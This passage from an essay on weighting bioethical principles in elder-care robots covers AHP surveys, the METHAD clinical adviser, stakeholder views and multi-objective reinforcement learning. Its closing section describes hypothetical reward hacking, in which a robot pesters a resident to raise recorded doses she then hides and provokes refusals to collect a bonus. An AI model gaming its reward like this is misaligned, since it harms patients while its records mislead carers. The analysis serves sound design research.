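Page (2012), in *The four principles*, used this method with 94 first-year psychology students (average age 21.5) at the University of Queensland, who took part as a course requirement. Page separated confidentiality and truth-telling from autonomy, which gave six principles and 15 pairs to compare. The students saw each principle as a general statement, such as "One has a moral obligation to help other people", without reference to a particular patient.

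The average weights were:

- non-maleficence 0.25
- autonomy 0.16
- justice 0.16
- confidentiality 0.16
- beneficence 0.15
- truth-telling 0.12

Only non-maleficence stands out clearly. The students' order therefore differs from that of Pontier and Hoorn, who put autonomy first. It also differs from the same students' answers when Page asked them directly to rank the principles. Half of them put justice in their top two and only 22% put autonomy there, although the two principles have the same average weight.

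People's weights differed widely, which the averages don't show. Page prints the weights of three students. Person A gave the most weight to autonomy, at 0.27. Person B gave non-maleficence 0.48 and autonomy 0.07, and Person C gave almost half of the total to confidentiality.

Most students also contradicted themselves. Their average consistency ratio was 0.32, more than three times Saaty's limit. Person A's answers, which the article gives in full, have a ratio of about 0.29. This student rated non-maleficence equal to both autonomy and beneficence, but rated autonomy seven times as important as beneficence, so no weights can satisfy all three answers.

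Page points out that people who answer inconsistently may still be doing the task properly, since they may be judging the principles on more than one dimension. Leaving out the most inconsistent students did not change the average weights. The scale also causes some of the inconsistency, because it stops at 9. Someone who rates one principle at 5 against a second, and the second at 5 against a third, would have to rate the first at 25 against the third to be consistent.

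### Do the weights predict what people think is right?

A care robot's weights are useful only if they lead to the right decisions about particular patients. Page therefore gave the students four medical scenarios and asked how ethical the action in each was and whether they would do the same. One scenario concerned a patient's choice to end their own life, and another concerned a blood transfusion for a child whose parents were Jehovah's Witnesses.

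The students' weights had almost no connection with their judgements. The 24 correlations between a principle's weight and a scenario's rating ranged from −0.17 to 0.12, and none was statistically significant. In the end-of-life scenario, differences in the weight of autonomy accounted for about 1% of the differences in judgement.

A sample of 94 people could easily miss a weak link, and Page notes that the weights varied little, which makes any link harder to find. But a strong link would have shown up. Page's preferred explanation is that nobody yet has a model of how people use principles when they decide. Page also considers that the details of a case may "re-weight" the principles, so that general weights no longer matter much. This is consistent with an earlier study Page cites, in which Israeli social workers changed the importance of their principles from case to case.

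If the second explanation is right, it is a serious problem for a robot with fixed weights, because the students could report such weights but didn't use them to decide. But they were psychology students judging dramatic cases, and experienced nurses might apply their principles more consistently to routine refusals.

### The students' weights in a robot

The students' average weights would make a robot rather pushy. Take the patient who refuses, on religious grounds, an antibiotic against complications that are unlikely to be severe. With the students' weights in Pontier and Hoorn's formula, and no bonus for full autonomy, the totals are:

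- Try again: (0.16 × −0.5) + (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.15 × 0.5) = 0.12
- Accept: (0.16 × 1) + (0.25 × −0.5) + (0.15 × −0.5) = −0.04

The robot tries again, even though the patient's decision is fully autonomous and the risk is mild. Pontier and Hoorn's own weights give the right result in this case without the bonus.

The three students would have produced different robots. The table again leaves out the bonus.

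| Weights | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Religious refusal, milder complications | Refusal of chemotherapy, in denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pontier and Hoorn | 1 | 0.74 | 0.52 | Accept | Try again |
| Students' average | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Try again | Try again |
| Person A | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 | Accept | Try again |
| Person B | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.03 | Try again | Try again |
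| Person C | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.04 | Accept | Accept |

Person A's weights match the ethicists in both cases, but with the cancer patient the two totals are only about 0.01 apart.

The result also depends on how the researcher divided the principles. Beauchamp and Childress treat confidentiality and truth-telling as parts of autonomy. If a designer adds the weights for confidentiality and truth-telling to the weight for autonomy, it rises from 0.16 to 0.44. The robot then accepts the religious refusal, as it should, but it also leaves the cancer patient alone. If the students had compared this broader principle of autonomy with the others, they might not have given it 0.44, so the designer can't tell which figure represents their view.

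The analytic hierarchy process fixes only the ratios between the weights, so the effect of restoring the bonus depends on how the weights are scaled. With the current weights, a bonus of 2 is more than twelve times the weight of autonomy, and the robot accepts every fully autonomous refusal. If the designer first rescales the weights so that autonomy is 1, as in Pontier and Hoorn's formula, they become 1, 1.56 and 0.94, with the same ratios as before. With the same bonus, accepting the religious refusal of the life-saving antibiotic then totals 0.5 and trying again totals 2, so the robot tries to change the patient's mind.

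### Important compared with what?

A more basic problem with asking which principle is more important is that the answer depends on how much benefit and harm are at stake. A student thinking of deaths will rate non-maleficence higher than one thinking of bruises. Page deliberately left such details out of the statements.

Decision analysts have long known that they should not derive weights from importance alone. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a British government guide to comparing policy options, gives this advice using the example of a family choosing a car. Safety is obviously important, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should have little weight in the choice.

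The guide recommends a procedure called swing weighting. For each criterion, participants consider the difference, or swing, between the worst and best options. They give a weight of 100 to the criterion whose swing matters most. If another criterion's swing matters half as much, it gets 50.

A group of carers in the nursing home might do this for the heart drug. They might give 100 to the swing from a likely stroke to no stroke, and 40 to the swing from pestering the resident to leaving her in peace. For the vitamin, they would probably give her peace 100 and the harm almost nothing. The weights change because the stakes are different, even though the carers' values are the same.

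A robot with one set of weights for every pill therefore needs one scale of harm that covers every pill, and whoever supplies the weights has to know what the ends of that scale stand for. On Pontier and Hoorn's scale, a harm score of −1 includes probable death and −0.5 is a milder harm. The students gave non-maleficence a weight of 0.25, but their answers don't show which of these harms they had in mind. If it was death, the weight should stay at 0.25, but if it was the milder harm, the weight over the whole scale should be 0.5.

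The designer can also cause this problem later by changing the scale. Suppose a home uses the robot only for minor medicines, and someone adjusts the scale so that the worst harm any of them could prevent scores −1 instead of −0.5. A resident mistakenly refuses a tablet that would prevent only this harm. With the published weights, accepting her refusal scored 0.13 before the change and trying again scored −0.13. Accepting now scores −0.24 and trying again scores 0.24, so the robot starts to press her to take the tablet, even though it matters no more than before.

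People could correct for this by giving different weights when the range changes, but according to *Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* (2009), they often adjust too little. The article recommends global scales, which have fixed end points instead of running from the worst to the best of the options at hand. Global scales suit a care robot because it has to deal with both vitamins and heart drugs on the same morning.

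The British guide also recommends checking that the criteria are independent, and treats the answer "it depends on" another criterion as a warning sign. Carers would probably give that answer straight away, because how much a missed dose should count depends on whether the resident understands what she is refusing. This is why Pontier and Hoorn needed their bonus. Better questions about ranges would not remove that dependence.

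### Fitting the weights to committee cases

A designer can collect decisions and look for weights that reproduce them, instead of asking people about principles. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, did this with far more varied cases than earlier researchers had used. Their program, METHAD, advises on whether to go ahead with a medical treatment. It covers abortion, consent in children, advance directives and the withdrawal of life support, as well as refusals of treatment.

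They looked at three sources of cases. They rejected court judgments because courts consider factors irrelevant to medical ethics, and surveys because no survey could include enough detail about each patient. They chose the kind of case hospital ethics committees discuss, and took 69 from published casebooks. The casebooks often suggested an answer. When they did not, ethicists at the researchers' own institute in Munich specified what a committee would most likely decide.

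For each case, a METHAD user enters 20 inputs. They include how much the treatment could lengthen or improve the patient's life, how likely that is, what harm the treatment could do, and whether the patient has the capacity to decide. Two of the inputs are the patient's own values, namely how they rank a longer life against a better one and how much risk they are willing to take. METHAD takes its general weights from the casebooks but these two trade-offs from the patient.

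METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, which is a network of concepts joined by weighted arrows. Some of the concepts are inputs, such as capacity, and others are principles, such as autonomy. The arrow from capacity to autonomy is positive because more capacity means more autonomy. The program runs in steps:

1. Each concept adds up the values of the concepts that point to it, multiplied by the weights of the arrows.
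2. An S-shaped function squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1.
3. The concept passes this number on, and the process repeats until the numbers settle.
4. The last concept gives the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

Meier and colleagues found the weights with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose results come closest to the ethicists' answers, combines them into new sets and occasionally changes a number at random. To help the algorithm identify which facts matter, they added copies of cases with a single fact changed.

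They trained the program on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three splits. On the training cases, its recommendations differed from the ethicists' answers by 0.11 on average and were on the same side 92% of the time. On the test cases, the average difference was 0.23 and the agreement was 75%.

The network's answers differed from the ethicists' on a quarter of the new cases. Some drop in accuracy is normal, as Meier and colleagues say, and they would want hundreds more cases. The network has 54 weighted arrows, and each training set contained only about 46 original cases. Many different sets of weights would probably fit so few cases, just as many fit Pontier and Hoorn's six.

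The results also varied by topic. On new cases of patients refusing treatment, METHAD agreed with the ethicists 92% of the time, compared with 60% for futile treatment and 27% for mental health, where it had just three cases.

METHAD did well on refusals only after Meier and colleagues added more case variations in which autonomy decides the matter. Before that, its recommendation for treating competent patients against their will was between 0.3 and 0.6 too high. In many of the training cases, a large benefit with few side effects was a reason to treat, and the program had not learned that a competent refusal overrides it. Pontier and Hoorn had met the same difficulty and solved it with the bonus. METHAD's solution contains no explicit rule that a valid refusal stands, so a relative can't point to one.

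### Objections to METHAD

On their project page, *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues list more than two dozen commentaries on the article and say they answered some of them in a further paper.

Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, argue that the program is biased towards treatment, partly because it counts an output of exactly 0.5 as approval rather than as neutral. This seems a minor flaw in an adviser, because a doctor who sees 0.5 can tell that the case is close, and Meier and colleagues chose a graded output partly to flag such cases. It would matter more in a robot, which has to do something even when the scores are equal.

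Coin and Dubljević also say that METHAD puts too much emphasis on consequences because it evaluates outcomes twice, once as benefits and once as harms. In METHAD, beneficence covers the good a treatment may do, and non-maleficence covers its risks and side effects. These can be separate effects, whereas Pontier and Hoorn counted the same lost months under two principles. Still, two of METHAD's three principles concern outcomes, and its early errors in cases where competent patients refused treatment tended to favour treatment.

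The program leaves out justice, the fourth principle, and Coin and Dubljević count this omission as another source of bias. Meier and colleagues left justice out because countries and philosophers disagree about what a fair distribution of care is, and any choice would have built one health system's politics into the program. A hospital would therefore have to settle questions of fairness separately.

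The most important objection for the choice of weights is that many of the inputs are subjective, so the recommendation depends on who enters them. Two nurses who disagree about a patient's capacity will get different advice from identical weights. Meier and colleagues want patients to help answer the questions about their own preferences. This solves part of the problem, but it doesn't help with capacity, because patients can't judge their own.

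Meier and colleagues say they don't intend METHAD to run unsupervised in the foreseeable future, but Coin and Dubljević expect that others will try to put such programs into care robots anyway. They want researchers to test any such program with several groups of people and in several languages first. They also want machines to start with cases in which every moral consideration points the same way, unlike a resident's refusal of her heart drug.

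### Ethicists or the public?

METHAD and MedEthEx both take their answers from ethicists. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, objects that it is unclear what makes someone an expert in ethics in the way that a cardiologist is an expert on hearts. Careful, well-informed people weigh the same considerations differently, and so do specialists. Page mentions that the medical ethicist Raanan Gillon puts autonomy first, that the Hippocratic tradition puts avoiding harm first, and that other writers reject any ranking. A designer who gets weights from ethicists therefore has to choose which ethicists to ask, and that choice may determine the weights.

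Another possibility is to ask the public. One online survey about a care robot described a patient, Annie, who does not want to take her medicine. Without it she will develop one of eight conditions, from mildly impaired vision to acute schizophrenia. For each condition, 223 people in the United States said which of 12 actions the robot might take. Six of the actions affected her autonomy, from accepting her decision to holding her down and giving her the medicine by force. The other six affected her privacy, from doing nothing to messaging people on a list she could not change.

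The researchers were looking for rules on which nearly everyone agrees, not for weights. In about half of the combinations of action and condition, more than three quarters of the respondents gave the same answer. From these the researchers drew five rules:

- The robot should always repeat its request.
- It should never restrain her.
- If she would develop acute schizophrenia, it should not simply do nothing.
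- If the condition is severe, it should record her decision and tell her doctor or someone she trusts.
- If the condition is less severe, it should not restrict her in any way, for example by turning off the television until she takes the medicine.

The first rule conflicts with how Pontier and Hoorn score a second attempt. Respondents did not think that repeating the request violated Annie's autonomy, but the formula gives a second attempt −0.5 for autonomy. If that score were 0, then in the case of the patient who refuses the virus medicine because of rumours, trying again would score 0.26 and accepting the refusal 0.24, so the program would try again, against the ethicists' verdict. Disagreement about whether a second request violates autonomy can therefore change one of the six decisions, even if the weights stay the same.

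Respondents accepted somewhat more actions when the stakes were higher. In the researchers' regression, going from the mildest condition to the most severe raised the share of actions judged acceptable by about 10 percentage points for actions that affected Annie's autonomy and about 22 points for those that affected her privacy. People seem more willing to let a robot report a refusal than pressure the patient.

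Respondents agreed least on the hardest questions, such as whether the robot may restrict a patient with a severe condition. The survey also didn't tell them whether Annie understood what she was refusing. The ethicists' verdicts depend on this, so the rules can't replace the bonus or show how large it should be. Few respondents worked in health care. The median age was 34, so most respondents were deciding how a robot should treat other people, not themselves.

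The public may not want to choose the weights. In the interview study *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population* (2025), people stressed that elderly patients should decide for themselves whether to use a robot at all. It would be odd to leave that decision to the patient and then use a survey to decide how the robot behaves towards her.

### Staff, relatives and manufacturers

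Apart from the people being cared for, care staff know the situation best. Garratt, Tolton and colleagues (2026), in *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes*, interviewed ten care workers, nine residents and seven relatives in Australia. The workers said they met refusals every day, though not always from the same person. They wanted to be sure that the resident meant to refuse and understood the situation, not to judge whether the reason was good enough.

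Some of the reasons for refusing were good, but no table of harms and benefits would contain them. One man sometimes refused his diuretic, a drug that makes people urinate more, because he was going out for the day. A woman with dementia refused her medicine from a worker who was new to her. Another resident refused because temporary staff had brought a medicine that wasn't hers. Accepting that last refusal prevented harm, but the formula would have counted it as causing or allowing harm.

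These examples suggest asking nurses, but copying what they do is riskier. Garratt and colleagues cite earlier research in which staff persisted after a refusal whether or not the resident was competent, and sometimes hid medicine in food. One theme in their own interviews is "Competent to say yes, but not to say no". A robot that learned its weights from an ordinary ward might give autonomy very little weight.

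It would also have poor data to learn from. In the studies that Garratt and colleagues reviewed, between 52% and 99% of recorded refusals had no note of how or why they happened. A program trained on those records could learn that a resident refused and that a nurse came back, but it couldn't distinguish the man with the diuretic from someone who had forgotten what the tablet was for.

Different groups of carers do not always agree. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* describes a study in which Kim and colleagues gave medical staff and caregivers two dilemmas. When an older person would not take medicine despite a robot's reminders, both groups reached similar decisions. When the robot filmed someone in the bathroom to detect falls and the person asked it to stop, the medical staff wanted to respect the request at once, while the caregivers thought they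 needed to watch to do their job.

A second study by Kim and colleagues, described in the same article, used the analytic hierarchy process with experts from the care and robot industries. The experts ranked technological innovation and benefits to labour and health highest, and autonomy lower. They were rating what care robots do for society rather than how to treat one patient, so their ranking isn't directly comparable with the students'. But a manufacturer that took its weights from its own industry could easily build a robot that gives a resident's refusal less weight than she does.

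Some relatives would reject robot care altogether, even though they might be the obvious people to speak for a resident who can't speak for herself. In *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* (2025), participants unanimously opposed using robots to care for their relatives. They saw the care of older people as a family obligation and robot care as a violation of family values. No weight in the formula could express that view, because the formula only compares actions for a robot that is already in use.

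The same people may need different weights for different robots. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), caregivers often associated robots that help people move with greater autonomy and a better quality of life, but also saw them as especially risky. Their judgments of robots that monitor vital signs were more often negative. A set of weights that carers approved for a walking aid might therefore be wrong for a robot that checks whether someone takes her pills.

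For this reason it may be better to ask about tasks than about principles. *Which Values Matter* divided a robot's job of taking residents to therapy into six steps, such as finding the resident and giving the reminder. For each step, interview participants chose the three most important values from a set of 14 cards and explained why. This produces no numbers, but it lets someone say that privacy matters more when the robot enters a bedroom than when it moves down a corridor.

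### Letting the user set the weights

Misselhorn argues that when a decision mainly affects one person, that person's values should guide it. She considers it paternalistic for experts alone to decide what matters in someone's care. In her view, adding the public's opinions would not help, because the person would then be subject to a majority as well as to experts. She proposes that a home-care robot should act as its user's "moral avatar", an extension of the user's own moral character.

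Misselhorn would take the values from a fixed framework, the capability approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen. It lists what people need to flourish, such as health, bodily integrity and the chance to form their own idea of a good life. Interviews with older people would make the list more specific, and each user would then decide how much weight each item gets.

Misselhorn describes a training phase in which the robot would present everyday conflicts and ask the user to choose. It would ask, for example, how often to check on her when she isn't moving, and whether to record her health constantly and send the data to a hospital. A user who worries about her health may want frequent checks and constant monitoring, while another may find the checks annoying and the monitoring intrusive. The robot would build a profile from the answers, apply it to new situations and keep adjusting it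 as the user comments on what it does.

Nobody seems to have tested such a robot with users, but Pontier and Hoorn's formula shows how a user's answers to a few questions could narrow down a personal weight. Suppose a resident is asked what the robot should do if she refuses a tablet by mistake, and the tablet only prevents harm. She wants the robot to ask again if she risks a stroke, but not if she risks a headache. With an autonomy weight of 1, the first answer requires a non-maleficence weight above 0.5 and the second requires one below 1. Her neighbour wants it to ask again in both cases, so his weight must be above 1. Two questions are enough to make their robots behave differently, but not to determine whether her weight should be 0.6 or 0.9.

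Questions of this kind also avoid the problem with importance, because they specify what is at stake. They leave the choice to the person who has to live with the reminders. She is not the best judge of how likely a stroke is, so a doctor should still supply the harm scores.

Misselhorn insists that users must be able to overrule the robot at any time. If a resident refuses a pill and is clear about what she wants now, she can tell the robot to stop, and her refusal holds even if the profile from her training ranks health above independence. The weights would therefore matter mainly when she isn't deciding for herself, for example when she has forgotten a dose or doesn't respond.

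A user's stated values can also be distorted. Misselhorn discusses adaptive preferences, which are wishes shaped by hardship. Some old people believe that they don't deserve good care, or feel so useless that they doubt their right to live. A robot that accepted such a person's stated values would give her health very little weight. Misselhorn would raise the problem in interviews and group discussions rather than have experts overrule the user, and thinks that the fixed list of capabilities also helps. The list keeps health from being left out, though a user could presumably still rank it last.

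### Dementia and other residents

Misselhorn designed the proposal for people who are physically frail but mentally able and live at home. It is explicitly not for people with cognitive impairments or for care residences. Both exclusions apply to the woman in the nursing home who thinks she has already taken her blood thinner.

Extending it to her would be difficult because the robot learns from her reactions. If she begins to wave the robot away more often, it may infer that she now cares more about her independence, when she may instead have begun to forget what the tablets are for. A program that only adjusts weights can't distinguish the two cases, and in the second the robot would become less insistent just as she needed more help.

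One solution would be to fix the profile while she can still make decisions and treat it later as a kind of advance directive, a document in which people set out their wishes for a time when they can't decide. If a patient lacks capacity, METHAD checks how well any such directive fits the present decision. If there is no suitable directive, it checks how well a representative knows the patient's wishes. It relies on benefit and harm alone only if nobody knows them. A care robot could use an old profile in a similar way. Checking the fit would be useful because answers about headaches and strokes may be a poor guide to a decision about a new cancer drug.

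Buhr, Welsch and Shaukat discuss a related idea, "value preference profiles" for technology-assisted dementia care, in a 2024 paper cited in the review *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025).

A fixed profile still favours a person's earlier wishes over their present ones. Meier and colleagues report that a growing number of authors want doctors to take account of the preferences of patients who lack capacity, because such patients can often still express them. Suppose a resident said at 75 that she wanted every possible reminder, and at 83 she cries whenever the robot comes in. Her profile gives the reminder a high total, but her present distress counts as harm. The designer has to decide how much her earlier wishes should count against her present ones, and the profile can't supply that weight because it contains only the earlier ones.

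In a nursing home, one resident's weights also affect other people. Misselhorn would not let the owner of a self-driving car set its moral values, because the car can injure strangers. A robot at home with one user is different, and Misselhorn suggests that this may be a reason to give each person their own weights. But even a personal robot in a nursing home can call a nurse, and all the residents share the nurses. If one resident's weights make the robot call a nurse for every missed vitamin, the nurses have less time for a resident whose robot calls only in an emergency. The home could let each resident decide how often the robot repeats a reminder, but it would have to set a common rule for when a refusal is serious enough to fetch a nurse.

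## What changes when the weights steer a robot over time?

In a single choice, a weight only has to determine which of two actions the robot takes. A working robot returns to the same resident many times and plans several steps ahead, so a weight becomes a penalty that applies every time it acts. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty over the whole morning. Raising the weight of a principle can then have the opposite effect from the one the designer wanted.

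### When to stop reminding and call a nurse

Suppose a resident refuses her heart drug shortly before eight because she wrongly believes she has already taken it. From eight o'clock, the robot decides every half hour whether to remind her or call a nurse. It uses Pontier and Hoorn's weights of 1 for autonomy and 0.74 for non-maleficence. The other figures are invented:

- Each reminder costs 0.05 on autonomy and has a one-in-five chance of working.
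- Calling a nurse costs 0.5 on autonomy, because it reports her against her wishes, but it settles the matter.
- The missed dose does 0.02 of harm in the first half hour, 0.04 in the second, 0.06 in the third and so on.

Calling the nurse at once carries a penalty of 0.5. The robot can instead remind the patient and call the nurse half an hour later if that fails. At eight o'clock, the expected penalty for this option is 0.05 + 0.8 × (0.74 × 0.02 + 0.5) = 0.46, so the robot reminds her. The penalty for waiting rises as the harm grows. The expected penalty for a reminder is still just below 0.5 at half past nine, at 0.497, but reaches 0.509 at ten. The robot therefore gives four reminders and calls the nurse at ten.

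Changing one number at a time gives quite different mornings:

| Change | Reminders | Nurse called at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10:00 |
| Each reminder costs 0.08 instead of 0.05 | 1 | 8:30 |
| Weight of non-maleficence doubled | 2 | 9:00 |
| Weight of autonomy doubled | 8 | 12:00 |

The last row is surprising because a designer who raised the weight of autonomy to protect the resident from pestering would double the number of reminders. Doubling the weight doubles the penalties for reminders and nurse calls but leaves the penalty for harm from waiting unchanged, so the robot puts off the heavily penalized nurse call for longer. Raising only the penalty for reminders would work better.

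In these plans, the harm keeps growing until someone acts, but on Pontier and Hoorn's scale no harm can score worse than −1. If the harm is capped at a total of 1, which it reaches after nearly five hours, and the robot may also do nothing, the plan with the lowest average penalty under the original numbers never involves a nurse. The robot reminds her eight times, until half past eleven, and then stops. The average penalty is 0.41, compared with 0.43 for four reminders and then a nurse. By late morning much of the harm has already happened, so calling a nurse could no longer prevent enough to justify the penalty of 0.5. There is a one-in-six chance that all eight reminders fail, in which case she goes without the drug and nobody is told.

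### Learning from rewards

A designer who knows the probabilities and penalties can calculate such a plan. Otherwise the robot can learn one through reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a reward or penalty for each, and gradually finds a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) that collects as much reward as possible in the long run.

Such programs usually count later rewards for less. With a discount factor of 0.7, each step of delay reduces a reward or penalty to 70% of its value. If a step is half an hour, harm three hours away counts for only 12% of what it would now, so 0.7 would be a poor setting for a robot that has to account for the risk of strokes.

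Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses a separate reward for each aim, such as benefit, safety and autonomy. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends this approach because it makes trade-offs between values explicit. The program still needs a way to choose an action when these rewards conflict. According to *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024), researchers often combine the rewards in a weighted sum so that they can use methods designed for a single reward.

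### A balanced policy that no weights select

Suppose the robot also takes the resident for walks, and the designer rates three policies from 0 to 1 for benefit and safety:

- Walk as far as she can manage: (1, 0)
- Take short walks with rests: (0.4, 0.4)
- Keep her in her chair: (0, 1)

No weighted sum of benefit and safety will select the short walks, though many carers would choose them. If benefit has a weight of w and safety has the remaining 1 − w, exhausting her scores w, the short walks score 0.4, and keeping her in her chair scores 1 − w. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so one of the two extreme policies scores higher than the short walks. As the designer moves weight from safety to benefit, the robot switches straight from keeping her in her chair to exhausting her. If the short walks had scored 0.6 on both, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected them.

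Alternating between the two extremes gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the short walks on both counts. That is a good reason to reject the short walks if only the long-run average matters, as it might for deliveries. But a day of dangerous walking does not become acceptable because she spends the next day in a chair.

A different formula would select the short walks. For example, the robot could rank each policy by the lower of its benefit and safety scores, which is 0.4 for the short walks and 0 for the others. But this would make learning harder. Unlike with a weighted sum, the best next step would depend on how much benefit and safety the robot has already achieved that day, so the robot would have to keep track of both.

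### Computing a weight that is large enough

A weighted sum can always select a policy that is best on one aim if that aim's weight is large enough. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, use this fact to calculate a weight for ethics instead of guessing it. Their agent has its own goal, and its ethical rewards consist of penalties for breaking norms and praise for good actions that go beyond them. They want it to learn the policy that does best on both ethical counts and, among such policies, best serves its own goal.

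The method has three steps:

1. Find all the policies that are best for some ethical weight.
2. Pick out the one with the best ethical scores.
3. Calculate how large the ethical weight must be for that policy to beat all the others.

They illustrate it with a small computer game in which an agent on its way to a destination finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish at another agent, push it aside harmlessly or take it to a bin. Reaching the destination earns 20 and each move before that costs 1. Hitting the other agent costs 10 in ethical reward, and using the bin earns 10. After discounting, three policies remain:

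| Policy | Own goal | Penalties | Praise | Best if the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Avoid hitting anyone but ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

At a weight of 0.7, using the bin gives a total of 0.59 + 0.7 × 2.4 = 2.27, the same as ignoring it. Any higher weight makes using the bin the best choice, so the researchers set the weight at 0.71. An agent using a standard learning method then learned to use the bin.

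The 0.7 depends on the scale of the ethical rewards, so it does not measure how important civility is. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) repeated the game with smaller ethical rewards, so that using the bin scored 0.24 instead of 2.4. The weight then had to exceed 7 to produce the same behaviour. A designer therefore couldn't copy a computed weight into a robot that uses a different scale.

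### What the guarantee assumes

The mathematical guarantee holds only if the rewards describe ethical behaviour correctly and the agent's learning method can find the best policy. It also covers only the agent's final policy. During learning, the agent can still break the norms, though it is penalised for doing so, so a care robot would have to do this part of its learning away from residents.

For the refused pill, the most serious assumption is that at least one policy does as well as possible on both penalties and praise. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues justify it with the philosophical principle that "ought implies can". The rubbish game satisfies this assumption because the agent can use the bin without hitting anyone. In the nursing home, there may be no such policy if the designer penalises reporting a resident against her wishes and praises getting her the heart drug.

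The method therefore weighs ethics as a whole against the robot's task, and doesn't settle how much autonomy should count against beneficence. It would still have helped with the companion robot described earlier, whose goal was to get doses taken. The moral sum favoured accepting the religious patient's refusal by 0.98, but the robot's goal favoured trying again by 1. For the robot to accept the refusal, morality has to weigh at least 1.03 times as much as the goal, rounded up to two decimals.

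### From one value to several

In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (2023), Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extended the method to several values in a fixed order of priority. The agent's own goal counts as one of the values but can't come first. They proved that, in any environment with a finite number of situations and actions, some set of weights makes the agent follow the order strictly, so that no gain on a lower value makes up for a loss on a higher one.

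One example is a simulated car that should put safety first, then comfort, then reaching its destination. The computed weights are 0.55 for safety, 0.75 for comfort and 1 for the destination. The most important value has the smallest weight because the method looks for the smallest rewards that make the right policy score highest, and in this simulation 0.55 was enough to keep the car from hitting pedestrians. Relatives who read a care robot's weights as a list of its priorities would get the order backwards.

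Beauchamp and Childress refused to put the principles in a strict order, and calculating the weights precisely doesn't answer their objection. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that bioethicists consider the principles equally important at first sight, but point out that people commonly rank them for a particular setting.

Computing time is a further limit. The program handled seven values and more than 800,000 situations in just under five hours, but the time grows exponentially with the number of values. The four principles alone would be manageable, but a realistic description of a nursing home would probably contain far too many situations. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* that changing the order of the values changes how the car behaves.

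### Teaching beneficence with apples

Larger problems require approximate methods. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, taught beneficence to five simulated agents that each need 40 apples to survive. Efficient agents pick an apple on 85% of attempts and inefficient agents on 15%, so the inefficient agents survive only if the others put apples in a shared donation box.

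An agent that gives away an apple loses 1 in reward on its own goal. If it already has enough to survive, it gains 0.7 in ethical reward. On these figures alone, the ethical weight would have to exceed 1.43 for a gift to raise the agent's total reward. The researchers found the weight by trial. They first trained agents that always put ethics first, to see how high the ethical score could go. They then chose a weight, trained new agents with it, and raised or lowered it depending on whether the agents came close to that score. After six rounds, they settled on 2.5 for a group with two efficient agents and about 1.72 for a group with four.

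With no ethical reward, the whole group survived 10% of the time in the first case and 66% in the second. With the computed weights, it survived 100% and 98% of the time. Weights of 5 or more made the agents less successful at their own goal and hardly improved their ethical score, so a designer can't simply choose a very large weight to be safe.

The group totals don't show differences between agents. In the group with four efficient agents, the inefficient one scored −18.1 on its own goal, compared with −7.9 under the policy the researchers were trying to reproduce. They explain that the efficient agents had learned to gather faster and left less for the others. In a nursing home, the total could be good even if the robot served one resident badly.

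In *HAVA*, Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) adjusted an agent's rewards using both written and unwritten norms, and tested this on a traffic problem. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses learning rewards from people's comparisons of whole sequences of behaviour. This could suit care, because a relative may find it easier to say which of two mornings went better than to give a reminder a numerical value.

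### Raising the score without helping the patient

A learning robot maximises the reward it receives, which is only a measure of what the designer wanted. Suppose a robot earns a reward whenever a tablet leaves the dispenser, and it can follow either of two policies for 30 days. Under the first, it explains what the tablet is for, and the resident takes 24 tablets from the dispenser and swallows them all. Under the second, it repeats the request until she gives in. She takes 28 tablets but hides ten in a drawer, so she swallows only 18. The second policy also requires 60 more reminders, each with a penalty of 0.05, or 3 in total.

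With a beneficence weight of 0.52, the four extra recorded doses are worth 2.08, which is less than the penalty for the extra reminders, so the robot learns to explain. If the designer raises the weight to 1 to make the robot give her health more priority, the extra doses are worth 4, and the robot learns to pester her. She then swallows six fewer tablets a month, although the robot's records show an improvement.

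The errors in scores discussed earlier could go in either direction, but a learner tries many policies and keeps whichever earns the most, so it tends to find the situations in which the measure gives too high a score. A computed ethical weight doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees that the learner chooses the policy with the best ethical score, even if that score is wrong.

Pontier and Hoorn's bonus rule would also be easy to exploit if a designer used it as a repeated reward. Asking again lowers the autonomy score by 0.5, and accepting another fully autonomous refusal adds a bonus of 2. Leaving the other scores aside, the robot gains at least 1.5 each time it provokes a new refusal from a resident who has already made up her mind. Giving the bonus only once per dose would remove this incentive.

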